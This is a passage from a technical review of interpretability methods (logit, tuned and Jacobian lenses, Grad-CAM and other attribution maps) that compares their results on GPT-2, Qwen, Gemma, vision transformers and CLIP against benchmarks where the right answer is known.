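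How closely a lens's output matches the final prediction is therefore a poor test of whether the lens shows what a state encodes. The match is also trivial at the last layer, where *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports agreement of more than 99% and rightly calls it a tautology. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the logit and Jacobian lenses also agree with each other at that layer by construction.

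Riccio and Maturo suggest extending their random-weight control by fitting tuned lenses to untrained networks, which would show more directly what the added map contributes. They used only the logit lens on such networks. They also point out that the released tuned lenses are severely undertrained, according to the 2025 version of the tuned-lens paper, so some published results may change with better-trained lenses.

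A more practical check is whether a finding holds with a different decoder. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced the logit lens with tuned lenses on 100 prompts and found no significant effect on its results, though it used only one random seed. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* compared the logit lens with Patchscopes, which decodes a state by inserting it into another run of the model. The two methods agreed on 75.6% of reasoning steps at the middle layers. In the other 24.4%, Patchscopes recovered the expected answer but the logit lens did not.

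Patchscopes results contradicted the logit-lens readouts in about a quarter of all steps, so the figures don't support the paper's conclusion that this independent method validates any mismatch between answer and reasoning that the lens detects. From these figures, an answer's presence in a logit-lens readout appears more dependable than its absence.

### The Jacobian lens on GPT-2

In 2026, a self-described beginner tested whether the Jacobian lens improves on the logit lens in GPT-2. The tester recorded how highly each lens ranked the word the model predicted on each of 60 prompts. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers of the small model (124 million parameters) and at 22 of 23 layers of the medium model (355 million). At the remaining layer, they differed by one rank. In the small model, the logit lens's median rank for that word stayed between 1 and 43, while the Jacobian lens's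 was in the thousands at the early layers.

A coding error is an unlikely explanation. The program reproduced the logit lens exactly when the identity matrix replaced the Jacobian, and its derivatives matched a numerical estimate to within one part in a million.

This measures closeness to the final prediction, and Gurnee and colleagues had already found that the Jacobian lens did worse on it through most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers. The tester also compared how much probability the readouts gave to the words one to five positions ahead, which is closer to the lens's purpose. In the small model, the Jacobian lens was about 8 to 9 nats behind at every distance, meaning it gave those words less than a two-thousandth of the probability the logit lens gave them. This is a more serious failure, but neither measure tests whether the Jacobian lens can find an intermediate concept that appears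 in neither the prompt nor the output.

The test also showed that a lens can rank the right word fairly high just because the word is common. GPT-2's final step adds a constant to each word's score regardless of the input, and this constant correlated at 0.656 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. When the tester subtracted the constant, the median rank at the earliest layer worsened from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens. Much of the logit lens's apparent success at that layer had therefore come from word frequency, though the Jacobian lens still did worse at every layer.

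When the tester kept only the largest 1% of the Jacobian's entries, the Jacobian lens appeared to win at 7 of 11 layers. But only nine different words ranked first across the 60 prompts, and all were generic filler. The remaining entries came from two components of the state that take extreme values in GPT-2. The lens was making nearly the same guess for every prompt, which scored well because commas and spaces are often the next token. Counting the different words that rank first across varied inputs would catch this problem, and the same count over patches from unrelated photographs would catch it in an image map.

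Several features of the test limit its conclusions. GPT-2 is old, both versions tested are small, and the logit lens works unusually well on it. The tester fitted the Jacobian on 30 sequences and later on 150, compared with 1,000 in the original work. Sample size probably wasn't decisive, since the larger sample changed little. Gurnee and colleagues also needed only ten prompts to beat the other lenses, although on a much larger model. The choice of token positions mattered more. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the average of the Jacobian lens's median ranks at early layers from 8,320 to 408, which was still far behind the logit lens. According to *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), the original recipe leaves out the first 16.

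### Replications on larger models

*JLence*, a reimplementation of the Jacobian lens, compared the two lenses on newer models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens's top word matched the model's prediction at least as often as the Jacobian lens's. In those of Qwen2.5-7B, the Jacobian lens matched more often, with 10.7% against 2.7% at layer 19. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2, the Jacobian lens matched 11% to 14% of the time at layers 19 to 26, against 6% to 8% for the logit lens, but the logit lens matched more often near the output. The GPT-2 result therefore doesn't hold for all models, though even the better lens usually didn't match the final prediction in the middle layers.

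The table shows how the lenses ranked "Paris" after a prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Ranks start at 0.

| Model | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rank 2–4 at layers 7–13 | Poor until about layer 22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rank 11–61 at layers 8–10 | Poor until about layer 22 |
| Gemma-2-2b | Rank about 89 at layers 7–8 | Poor until about layer 18 |
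| Gemma-2-9b | Rank 0 by layer 25 | Poor until layer 31 |

The answer appeared earlier with the Jacobian lens in every model, including the one in which the lens had no advantage on general text. But "Paris" often appears near "Eiffel Tower", so the early readout may reflect this association rather than a reasoning step through France. *J-Space* (2026) gives a somewhat cleaner example from Gemma-3-4b, with a prompt about the animal that spins webs. The Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. Each of these comparisons uses only one prompt.

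### Do the decoded directions matter to the model?

A state can encode information that the model doesn't use, as in Huang and Chang's vision transformer. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) asked VLMs yes-or-no questions about objects in images and tracked the scores of the two answers through the layers with a tuned lens. Small classifiers given only these scores could recover much of what the network had encoded about the object, including properties nobody had asked about.

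To test whether the model relies on the same directions in the residual stream as the tuned lens, Belrose and colleagues searched for the direction whose removal most changed the lens's output, then for the most influential direction perpendicular to it, and so on. They then removed each direction from the model's states by replacing the values along it with their average, and recorded how much the model's output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions' influence on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. They found no direction that mattered to the lens but not to the model, which would have counted as a failure.

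They also checked whether the two outputs changed in the same way. In Pythia 160M, the changes were more similar in later layers, and at every layer they were somewhat more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

These results support using the tuned lens to find directions that matter across many texts. They are weaker evidence about a single patch, because the influence test removed each direction at all positions at once, and a patch that decodes to "dog" may still have no effect of its own.

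Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to test the effect of particular concepts. For the intermediate word in multi-step questions, removing its Jacobian-lens direction changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the corresponding logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. They also exchanged one concept's direction for another's, such as France for China, and checked whether the answer changed to match. *J-Space* reports that this succeeded in 76 of 192 trials in one evaluation, and in 101 when the exchange was made at double strength. The decoded directions affect the answer, but often not enough to determine it.

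Removal also needs its own control, because deleting any large part of a state can damage a model. *JLence* removed 40 directions associated with the Jacobian lens from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model, and performance on multi-step reasoning fell by 35.6%. Removing an equally large random set lowered it by 31.8%. On simpler tasks, performance fell by 42.9% when the random set was removed and by 17.4% when the lens's directions were removed. *JLence* attributes its failure to reproduce Gurnee and colleagues' more selective effects to its smaller models and simpler way of choosing directions. That may be right, but the loss of reasoning performance in this model is not evidence that the model relied on the lens's directions in particular.

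## Experiments in which the right answer is known

Two attribution maps can agree and both be wrong. For example, Grad-CAM and a logit-lens map might both highlight the dog in a photo when the network answers "dog" because of the lawn. Randomisation tests may not reveal this error, because both maps can depend on the network's weights and still highlight the wrong part of the image. Some researchers therefore build networks, or choose tasks, where they know in advance which parts of the input can or should matter.

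### Grids of photographs

Rao, Böhle and Schiele compared eleven attribution methods on VGG11 and ResNet-18 in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*. They extended the comparison to seven convolutional networks, including VGG19 and ResNet-152, in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023).

Their first test, the grid pointing game, joins four ImageNet photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid. The network has classified each photograph on its own with at least 99% confidence. Unlike Yona and Greenfeld's two-object tasks, the test needs no further training. The experimenter computes a map for one of the four classes and scores it:

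score = positive attribution in that class's cell / positive attribution in the whole grid

A map confined to the right cell scores 1, and an even map scores 0.25.

The right answer in this test is not quite certain, because any part of the grid can influence the logit for any class. In one grid with two breeds of dog in opposite corners, covering the second dog changed the logit for the first breed. A map for the first breed that marked both dogs would therefore have been correct, but it would have received a lower score.

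The second test removes this doubt by disconnecting the cells. Each photograph goes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, so the score for the top-left photograph can't depend on the other three. Rao and colleagues put another photograph of the same class at the bottom right, where any attribution is wrong by construction. A milder version, which lets features near the borders mix, gave similar results.

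The table shows the general pattern.

| Method | Grid, maps at the pixels | Grid, maps at the last convolutional layer | Disconnected grid, last convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Very poor; median below 0.25 on VGG19 | Good | Marks both photographs of the class |
| Gradient times activation, Integrated Gradients | Noisy, little better than an even map | About as good as Grad-CAM | Nearly perfect |
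| Layer-wise relevance propagation, best settings | Good | Good | Nearly perfect |
| Occlusion (covering one region at a time) | Good for about half of the grids | Good | Good |

A small example shows why Grad-CAM fails when the cells are disconnected. Suppose each cell has one position, and a "dog" feature has the value 4 at the top left and bottom right and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the top-left logit is 1 at the top left and 0 in the other cells, so its average is 0.25. Grad-CAM multiplies the feature by this average, so it assigns 1 to both dogs and scores 0.5. Gradient times activation assigns 4 to the top-left dog and 0 to the other, and scores 1.

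The near-perfect scores of the gradient methods are less impressive than they look, because the gradient for a disconnected part is always zero. Grad-CAM's failure also doesn't extend to an ordinary ResNet, where averaging the gradient over the last feature maps changes nothing. It matters for networks that treat positions differently, such as the VGG-16 variant in which Grad-CAM highlighted animals that were invisible to the network. Rao and colleagues note that this could be a problem in practice if a network learns to rely on one fixed region.

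Relevance propagation did best overall, but its results depended heavily on its settings. With some rules, Rao and colleagues could move nearly all the relevance to the disconnected cells by rewriting the network without changing its output. A perfect score also doesn't show that a map is right within the correct cell, because nobody knows which pixels matter there.

### Comparing maps at the same depth

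Researchers usually compute Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer and other gradient methods at the input pixels. Grad-CAM then has to explain only the final step from features to class, which is much easier. When Rao and colleagues evaluated the methods at the same layer, the differences between some of them nearly disappeared. At the last layer, Integrated Gradients and gradient times activation located the right cell about as well as Grad-CAM did. In all seven networks, Grad-CAM did poorly except at layers near the output.

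Some of this convergence follows from algebra. ResNet-152 averages its last feature maps, so gradient times activation and Grad-CAM give the same map before the ReLU. Their similar scores on that network are therefore not independent evidence that either is right. The similarity on VGG19 is more informative, because its fully connected layers make the two maps differ.

Resolution matters as well as depth. On VGG19, the scores of last-layer Grad-CAM and pixel-level Integrated Gradients had a rank correlation of 0.30 across grids, and blurring the Integrated Gradients maps raised it to 0.78. On ResNet-152, blurring raised it from 0.16 to 0.48. These correlations are based on how well each method did on each grid, so they don't show that the maps matched cell by cell. They do suggest that fine and coarse maps often disagree because of noise rather than because they point to different objects.

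Suppose Grad-CAM reads the last feature maps of a ResNet and highlights a dog, while the logit lens reads layer 6 of a 12-layer transformer and favours "grass". The mismatch could come from the methods, the networks or the depths, and reading the transformer at layer 11 might remove it. Across two networks, fractional depth is only a rough guide to which layers correspond, so it is better to measure agreement at many depths than at one convenient pair of layers. Within one transformer, the experimenter can match the layers exactly, but must stop at the tokens that enter the last attention layer, because the gradient map is blank after that.

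Rao and colleagues did not test transformers, but we can predict what a logit lens would show on a disconnected grid. Suppose the experimenter blocks attention between the four cells and lets the class token attend only to the top-left one. The network still processes the second dog at the bottom right, so the patches there may decode to "dog" as strongly as before, even though they can't affect the answer. Grad-CAM, computed on the same patch tokens with gradients averaged over the whole grid, would probably mark the second dog too, in which case the two maps would agree on a region that the network's answer doesn't depend on.

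### Subjects and verbs

For language models, grammar can supply the expected answer. After "The dogs near the tree", a model should prefer "bark" to "barks" because the subject, "dogs", is plural. An attribution method should therefore assign more importance to "dogs" than to "tree".

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, introduced a method called ALTI-Logit and tested it on tasks of this kind. It starts from the fact that the final state at the last text position is a sum of everything the layers have added there. With biases left out and the scale of the final normalisation held fixed, the logit of a word with output weights w is

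logit = w · x + Σₗ w · m(l) + Σₗ Σⱼ w · a(l, j)

Here x is the initial vector at the last position, and m(l) is what the feed-forward block of layer l adds. This block processes each position separately. The vector a(l, j) is what attention in layer l adds from position j, after multiplication by the attention weights and the learned matrices.

By the later layers, position j holds a mixture of several input tokens, so ALTI-Logit divides the position's contribution to a logit among them according to their estimated shares. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, two positions contribute 10 and 4 to a logit. One input token makes up half of the first position's state and a quarter of the second's, so that token receives 5 + 1 = 6. The method does not distribute the feed-forward terms among the tokens.

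ALTI-Logit is related to the logit lens because both multiply internal vectors by the output matrix. Apart from normalisation, summing the formula's terms through a given layer gives the lens readout at the last position after that layer. The method therefore divides the changes between successive readouts among the input tokens. Unlike a lens, which decodes the whole state at "dogs" whether or not the answer depends on it, ALTI-Logit counts only what the answer's position receives. In the earlier three-patch example, patch A had a lens readout of 4 but contributed 1 to the logit, and a method like ALTI-Logit would report 1.

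### How the methods rank on grammar

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared ALTI-Logit with two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the logit back through the network and, at each layer, divides it among the inputs in proportion to their contributions. Standard LRP and ALTI-Logit treat the attention weights as constants, while the newer AttnLRP also passes relevance back through them. The comparison also included two gradient-based methods, one using the size of the gradient and the other using the gradient times the input.

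The test set had about 29,000 natural sentences, in which a parser had identified the subject of the verb. Each method explained the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb forms, in sentences where the model had chosen the correct form. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a subject token always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. Arras and colleagues did not adapt ALTI-Logit to BERT, whose design differs.

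| Model | ALTI-Logit | LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient size | Gradient times input | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | – | 0.637 | 0.705 | 0.718 | 0.316 | 0.149 |
| BERT large | – | 0.521 | 0.580 | 0.551 | 0.249 | 0.149 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.808 | 0.706 | 0.634 | 0.551 | 0.353 | 0.360 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.852 | 0.754 | 0.658 | 0.546 | 0.408 | 0.360 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.623 | 0.533 | 0.814 | 0.366 | 0.407 | 0.326 |
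| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.557 | 0.622 | 0.764 | 0.311 | 0.413 | 0.326 |

The best method differs by model. ALTI-Logit leads by a wide margin on GPT-2, as does AttnLRP on Llama, and Arras and colleagues can't yet explain the reversal. Gradient times input performs at or only slightly above chance on GPT-2. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) shows that when several attended tokens carry similar information, softmax can compensate for a change in any one of them, which is one possible reason for weak gradients.

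The choice of measure also matters. LRP slightly outperforms ALTI-Logit on both GPT-2 models when methods are compared by the share of positive attribution that falls on the subject. Even the best method for each model puts only 22% to 41% of its positive attribution on the subject. A fourth measure requires every subject token to score above zero and every other token to score zero or less. Most methods did worse than random scores on this measure. Arras and colleagues reasonably attribute that result to the measure itself, since other words may also support the right verb form.

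The answers a benchmark treats as correct can be wrong. According to Arras and colleagues, the earlier benchmark by Ferrando and colleagues took the first subject in each sentence as the evidence. In "When the cats sleep, the dog barks", that would be "cats", although "barks" agrees with "dog". With the correct subjects, ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank on GPT-2 small was 0.81 instead of about 0.60. Benchmark errors therefore caused roughly half of the method's apparent shortfall from a perfect score.

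Even a correct parse shows only which word should determine the verb's form. In "Many dogs bark", the model could instead use "many" to tell that the verb should be plural. Ferrando and colleagues left out two groups of sentences for this reason. Limiting the test to correct predictions makes it likely that the model used the subject, but doesn't prove it. Changing "dogs" to "dog" and checking whether the model's preferred verb form changes would give more direct evidence.

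### Planted shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) created one by placing every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. When a convolutional network trained on these images was shown only backgrounds, it gave 97% of them the label of the animal they had been paired with, so it had learned the shortcut.

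The saliency maps emphasised the background. For 13 of the 15 methods, the maps had a structural similarity of between 0.44 and 0.70 to an ideal map that marked all of the background and none of the animal. The other two methods scored below 0.08. A second comparison weighted the ideal map by each method's own attribution for the background alone, and all 15 methods scored 0.78 or more. That comparison is too lenient, because it partly compares a method with itself. VarGrad, which measures how much gradients vary under noise, scored 0.075 on the first comparison and 0.98 on the second.

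In one study, 54 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). With plain gradients or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a normal network and 2 for one with a background shortcut. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted unexpected regions, yet some still recommended the faulty network.

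The participants' task is harder if the cue is subtle or nobody has told them to look for one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays and dog photographs. To confirm that a network used the cue, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the answer switched to the cue's class. To count as a shortcut network, a network had to switch more than 85% of the time, and to count as normal, less than 10%.

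The table gives the similarity between each method's map and a map that marks only the tag. Every image contains the tag.

| Method | Bone age, shortcut network | Bone age, normal network | Dog breeds, shortcut network | Dog breeds, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
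| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The four methods marked the tag, even for networks that hardly used it. For dog breeds, the plain gradient matched the tag better in the normal network than in the shortcut network. All four methods did poorly on the blurred background.

In a second user study, with 200 people, the median rating of a shortcut network was 4 without any explanation. With SmoothGrad it was 3, whether or not participants had been warned about possible shortcuts. The maps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the network. *Explainer Divergence Scores*, published the same year, is more hopeful. According to its full title, some explanations may be effective even when the shortcut is unknown.

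None of these experiments reports results for Grad-CAM, but a small test in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) does. A network learned to associate a white corner square with cars. On images with the square, the Grad-CAM map peaked there 100% of the time, and a plain saliency map 96%. On images without it, the maps still peaked in that corner 92% and 56% of the time. The textbook treats Grad-CAM's 92% as a success, on the grounds that the network still relies on that corner. It may, since a missing square can also be informative, but the peak alone doesn't establish this. Changing the empty corner and measuring the logit would show whether the network relies on it.

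### Showing that the network uses the cue

The designer of such an experiment knows where the cue is, but that location is the right answer only if the network uses the cue and little else. The 97% accuracy on empty backgrounds shows that the background was enough for the 2020 network, but not that the network ignored the animals, so a map that marked part of a dog was not necessarily wrong. Placing dogs in front of a sky would have tested whether the network ignored them. The 2022 switching test is stronger, because the tag had to override everything else in the image.

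In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of network to tell cats from dogs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats in the first kind's training pictures, on half of each in the second's, and on none in the third's. They measured performance as the probability that a network ranked a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. For the first kind, this probability fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the label, which confirms that the network used the watermark.

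Five attribution methods, not including Grad-CAM, gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance in all three networks. Whether a test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, while whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect how conspicuous a feature is, and that earlier successes at finding watermarks need to be re-examined.

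The evidence is strong that these maps can't distinguish an informative watermark from an uninformative one, but weaker that they misidentify what a network relies on. The network trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean images but 0.85 on the set where watermarks were mostly on dogs, so the watermarks affected its output, and a map that highlighted them could have been right. A network trained with uninformative watermarks may also need to process them to detect the animal underneath.

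However, reliance can't easily explain another of their results. When they reversed the colour encoding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, the networks performed about as well as before. But in the maps from Integrated Gradients and two other methods, the watermark now generally lowered the importance of its area instead of raising it. These methods multiply by the input values, so the encoding probably influenced the maps. Grad-CAM multiplies by feature maps instead, so it would need its own test.

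Varying how often the cue appears in training can show whether a map reflects how strongly the network relies on it. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), the share of the most important pixels that fell inside a planted patch rose as the patch became more common. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) found a less regular relation in a network that distinguished horses from zebras. As the share of relevant training images with a watermark rose beyond a quarter, the watermark's average importance rank improved only from about 2.3 to 1.5, while its effect on accuracy grew from 3.6% to 50%. The rank revealed the shortcut even when the network relied on it only slightly, but barely changed as that reliance became total.

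## Both kinds of map compared with outlined objects

Testing maps on planted shortcuts usually requires training a special network. For ordinary photographs, researchers more often compare a map with a hand-drawn outline of the object. A map that matches the outline is plausible, meaning it looks right to people, but it is faithful only if it marks what the network relied on. If a classifier labels a photo "dog" because of the lawn, a map that marks only the dog is plausible but unfaithful. A faithful map would mark the lawn and get the lowest possible score for overlap with the dog.

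### Patches on and off the object

Vilas and colleagues took their patch readouts mainly from photographs in ImageNet-S, a subset of ImageNet with outlined objects. The table breaks down the last-layer results for their seven vision transformers. In the model names, B and L mean base and large size, and the number is the patch width in pixels.

| Network | Patches that rank the correct class first |
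|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 60.73% |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.04% |
| ViT-L/16 | 72.58% |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained with better labels | 78.52% |
| ViT-B/16, with a module that aligns all tokens with the classes | 79.64% |
| ViT-B/16, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 (only 100 classes) | 90.35% |
| ViT-B/16, averages its patch tokens instead of using a class token | 52.09% |

The only network whose answer depends on these final patch states has the lowest share, so a high share is not evidence that a network's answer depends on them.

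In ViT-B/32, the correct class ranked first at 71.91% of the patches on the object and 56.24% of those in the background. The object patches also reached the correct class in earlier layers. The difference in percentages is real but small for the purpose of locating the object. If the overall 60.73% is the average of the two groups weighted by their size, about 29% of the patches lay on the object, and roughly two thirds of the patches that ranked the correct class first were in the background. A map of those patches would have an overlap with the object of about 0.30, compared with 0.29 for marking the whole photograph.

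Background patches could decode to "dog" because attention brings them information from the dog, or because the output weights for "dog" partly respond to lawns. To separate these explanations, Vilas and colleagues deleted either the background or the object patches from the input. Without the background, the share of object patches that decoded to the correct class fell from 71.91% to 44.70%. Without the object, the share of background patches that did so fell from 56.24% to 38.68%, still hundreds of times the chance level. The network had evidently learned to associate classes with their usual surroundings, so a map that marks the lawn may correctly show where "dog" is encoded, even though marking it counts as an error when the map is compared with the dog's outline.

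Context matters in the other direction too. When patches could not attend to one another, the 0.12% that remained was about what guessing among 1,000 classes would give. Blocking attention between the patches and the class token changed nothing.

A patch can also decode to the correct class when the network misclassifies the photograph. ViT-B/32 classified 81.71% of the photographs correctly, but 95.58% had at least one patch where the correct class ranked first. So in at least 13.87% of the photographs, a patch decoded to the correct class but the network gave a different answer.

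For explaining predictions, Vilas and colleagues proposed a different map, which combines the lens with a gradient. It decodes the class token after each layer and calculates how much the readout for the chosen class would improve if the class token paid slightly more attention to a given patch. Adding up these gradients over all layers gives one score per patch. They tested the scores on ViT-B/32 by removing patches in order of importance and measuring the area under the accuracy curve:

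| Order of removal | Gradient map based on the lens | Established relevance method | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least important first | 83.63% | 84.54% | Higher |
| Most important first | 41.28% | 39.29% | Lower |

In both removal orders, the new map did slightly worse than the established method, which also combines attention and gradients. Both orders clearly beat random removal, and the network kept its accuracy after losing up to 60% of the patches that the new map ranked lowest.

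Linear probes, simple classifiers that Vilas and colleagues trained separately for every layer and position, did much worse on this test. In some layers the probes decoded the class more accurately than the lens, but their scores did not predict which patches mattered to the answer. Vilas and colleagues count this as an advantage of their framework over probing. However, they compared the probes' readouts with a gradient map, not with plain lens readouts, so the result gives no reason to think that a patch matters because the lens decodes it to "dog".

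### Accurate networks with inverted maps

The modest match between lens maps and objects also depends on the network. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) compared lens maps from 25 image classifiers with object outlines. For each photograph, they averaged the correct class's score over the object patches and over the background patches, and recorded which average was higher. They normally decoded the second-to-last layer, whose patch tokens can still influence the class token.

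In 19 classifiers, the object had a higher average score than the background in more than two thirds of the photographs. These include four of the types that Vilas and colleagues studied. Two classifiers showed no clear tendency, and in four the background had the higher scores. The table shows some examples.

| Classifier | Photographs with higher scores on the object | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 98.4% | 91.2% |
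| ViT-B/32 | 97.5% | 89.1% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 63.5% | 92.6% |
| ViT-B/16, trained with sharpness-aware minimisation | 6.4% | 92.4% |
| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4% | 90.6% |

The 97.5% for ViT-B/32 is compatible with the weak overlap calculated above, because the object's average only has to be higher, even if only slightly. The inverted networks are more surprising, because they classify about as well as the others and stayed inverted when Schaffer and colleagues corrected for the length of the patch vectors.

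For example, suppose one network stores the evidence for "dog" at a patch as 4, and its last attention layer passes the value on unchanged. A second network stores it as −4, and its last attention layer reverses the sign. The class token receives 4 in both networks, so the logits are equal, but the lens gives 4 at the patch in the first network and −4 in the second. Gradient times activation gives 4 in both, because the gradient and the activation both change sign.

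Schaffer and colleagues prove a fuller version of this for a one-layer transformer and an artificial classification task. The network can compute the best possible classifier, with exactly the same logits, whether its lens map is on average aligned with the object or inverted. In a limiting case, the map is flat. The training loss depends only on the outputs, so it doesn't favour one kind of map over another. In experiments with small transformers, retraining on the same data with a different random seed sometimes turned an aligned map into an inverted one.

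The theorem doesn't predict which kind of map a real network will have, and the experiments did not cover gradient-based maps. But the theorem does show that an inverted lens map isn't evidence that the network relies on the background, although this is a common inference. An aligned map likewise isn't evidence that the network relies on the object.

Inversion is typical of CLIP and similar models, which have one encoder for images and one for text. Training brings the vector for an image close to the vector for its caption. To classify a photograph, the user compares it with captions such as "a photo of a dog" and takes the closest. Schaffer and colleagues measured 41 such models, and in each one the object had the higher average in at most 22.5% of the photographs.

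### Grad-CAM and lens maps on the same benchmark

It is nevertheless possible to get a map of the dog out of CLIP. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, decode what each patch sends to the class token instead of the patch's own state. A transformer divides each attention layer into several heads, which attend to the image separately. The contribution of patch i is a sum over all layers l and heads h:

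c(i) = Σₗ Σₕ P a(i, l, h) W(l, h) z(i, l)

Here z is the patch's state when it enters the layer, W is the matrix the head applies to it, a is the class token's attention to the patch, and P is the final projection into the space shared by images and captions. The patch's score for "dog" is the match between c(i) and the text vector for "dog", minus the average match for all classes. ALTI-Logit applies the same principle to language models.

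Gandelsman and colleagues compared these maps with outlines in 4,276 ImageNet photographs, and their comparison includes Grad-CAM. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024) later used the same benchmark for logit-lens maps, but without Grad-CAM, in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*. They tested LLaVA-1.5, a VLM that passes the output of a CLIP image encoder to a language model with 7 billion parameters. For each patch, they took the highest probability that the output matrix gave the object's name at any layer, with LLaVA supplying the name. They then used a cut-off to divide the 24-by-24 grid of probabilities into object and background.

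In the table, pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that the map places on the correct side of the outline, and mIoU is an average of the overlap described earlier. mAP measures how well the map's values rank object pixels above background pixels, without a cut-off. The rows for LLaVA and CLIP at 336 pixels come from Jiang and colleagues, and the others come from Gandelsman and colleagues.

| Map | Network | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
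|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | CLIP | 65.67 | 43.83 | 76.05 |
| Grad-CAM | CLIP | 70.27 | 44.50 | 70.30 |
| Contributions to the class token | CLIP | 75.21 | 54.50 | 81.61 |
| Raw attention | CLIP, 336 pixels | 69.81 | 45.19 | 77.30 |
| Contributions to the class token | CLIP, 336 pixels | 75.57 | 53.60 | 80.22 |
| Raw attention | LLaVA-1.5 | 67.28 | 39.27 | 73.96 |
| Logit lens | LLaVA-1.5 | 76.16 | 54.26 | 79.90 |

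The logit lens in LLaVA has an mIoU almost 10 points higher than Grad-CAM in CLIP, but this doesn't make it the better method. The Grad-CAM map explains how well CLIP's image vector matches a caption. The lens map decodes states inside a language model that has processed the image further, and it can use the most favourable layer for each patch. Two of the methods appear in both studies, and their mIoU differs by only about one point between the studies, so the difference in CLIP versions probably matters little, but this comparison doesn't measure the effect of adding a language model.

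The Grad-CAM row also uses only one of several methods. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of how papers adapt Grad-CAM, reports that the "feature map" in a transformer may be the patch tokens, the attention matrices, the output of an attention layer or several other things. Some of these choices would give a very different heatmap, and the patch tokens after the last layer would give a blank one.

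Even within CLIP, Grad-CAM's rank depends on the measure. It scores 4.6 points higher than raw attention in pixel accuracy but 5.75 points lower in mAP. Pixel accuracy is the easiest of the three measures to score well on without locating the object. If an object covers 30% of a photograph, a map that marks nothing still gets 70% of the pixels right. Neither study reports a control, such as a fixed blob in the middle of the picture, that would show how much of each score comes from photographers centring their subjects.

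*GETAM* (2021) provides a closer comparison. It introduced a gradient-weighted attention map and tested CAM and Grad-CAM on vision transformers as baselines. On PASCAL VOC, another set of outlined photographs, its map's mIoU was 16.4 points above CAM's and 9.2 above Grad-CAM's, so Grad-CAM was 7.2 points ahead of CAM. If CAM here means applying the class weights to each patch token, it is a lens map, and Grad-CAM matched the outlines better than the lens did. The outline evidence therefore doesn't favour either tool in general.

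### A good match from a model that uses the background

CLIP's contribution maps match object outlines better than the other CLIP maps in the table, but Gandelsman and colleagues also show that CLIP relies on backgrounds. They tested it on Waterbirds, which consists of cut-out photographs of water birds and land birds placed on water or land backgrounds. Models tend to misclassify birds on a background that doesn't match their type. CLIP ViT-L/14 had an accuracy of 47.7% on the worst combination of bird and background.

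They then looked for attention heads whose output mostly matched descriptions of places, such as "Urban park greenery", and replaced these heads' direct contributions with their averages. Accuracy in the worst combination rose to 72.9%, compared with 57.7% in the best of five trials that removed ten random heads instead. In the larger ViT-H/14, accuracy rose much less, from 37.2% to 43.3%.

The two results come from different photographs. A contribution map for a misclassified water bird might well mark the land behind the bird, and would then be faithful. But average overlap on ImageNet would not reveal such cases. Many ImageNet objects appear in their usual surroundings, where a network that uses only the object and one that also uses the background give the same answer.

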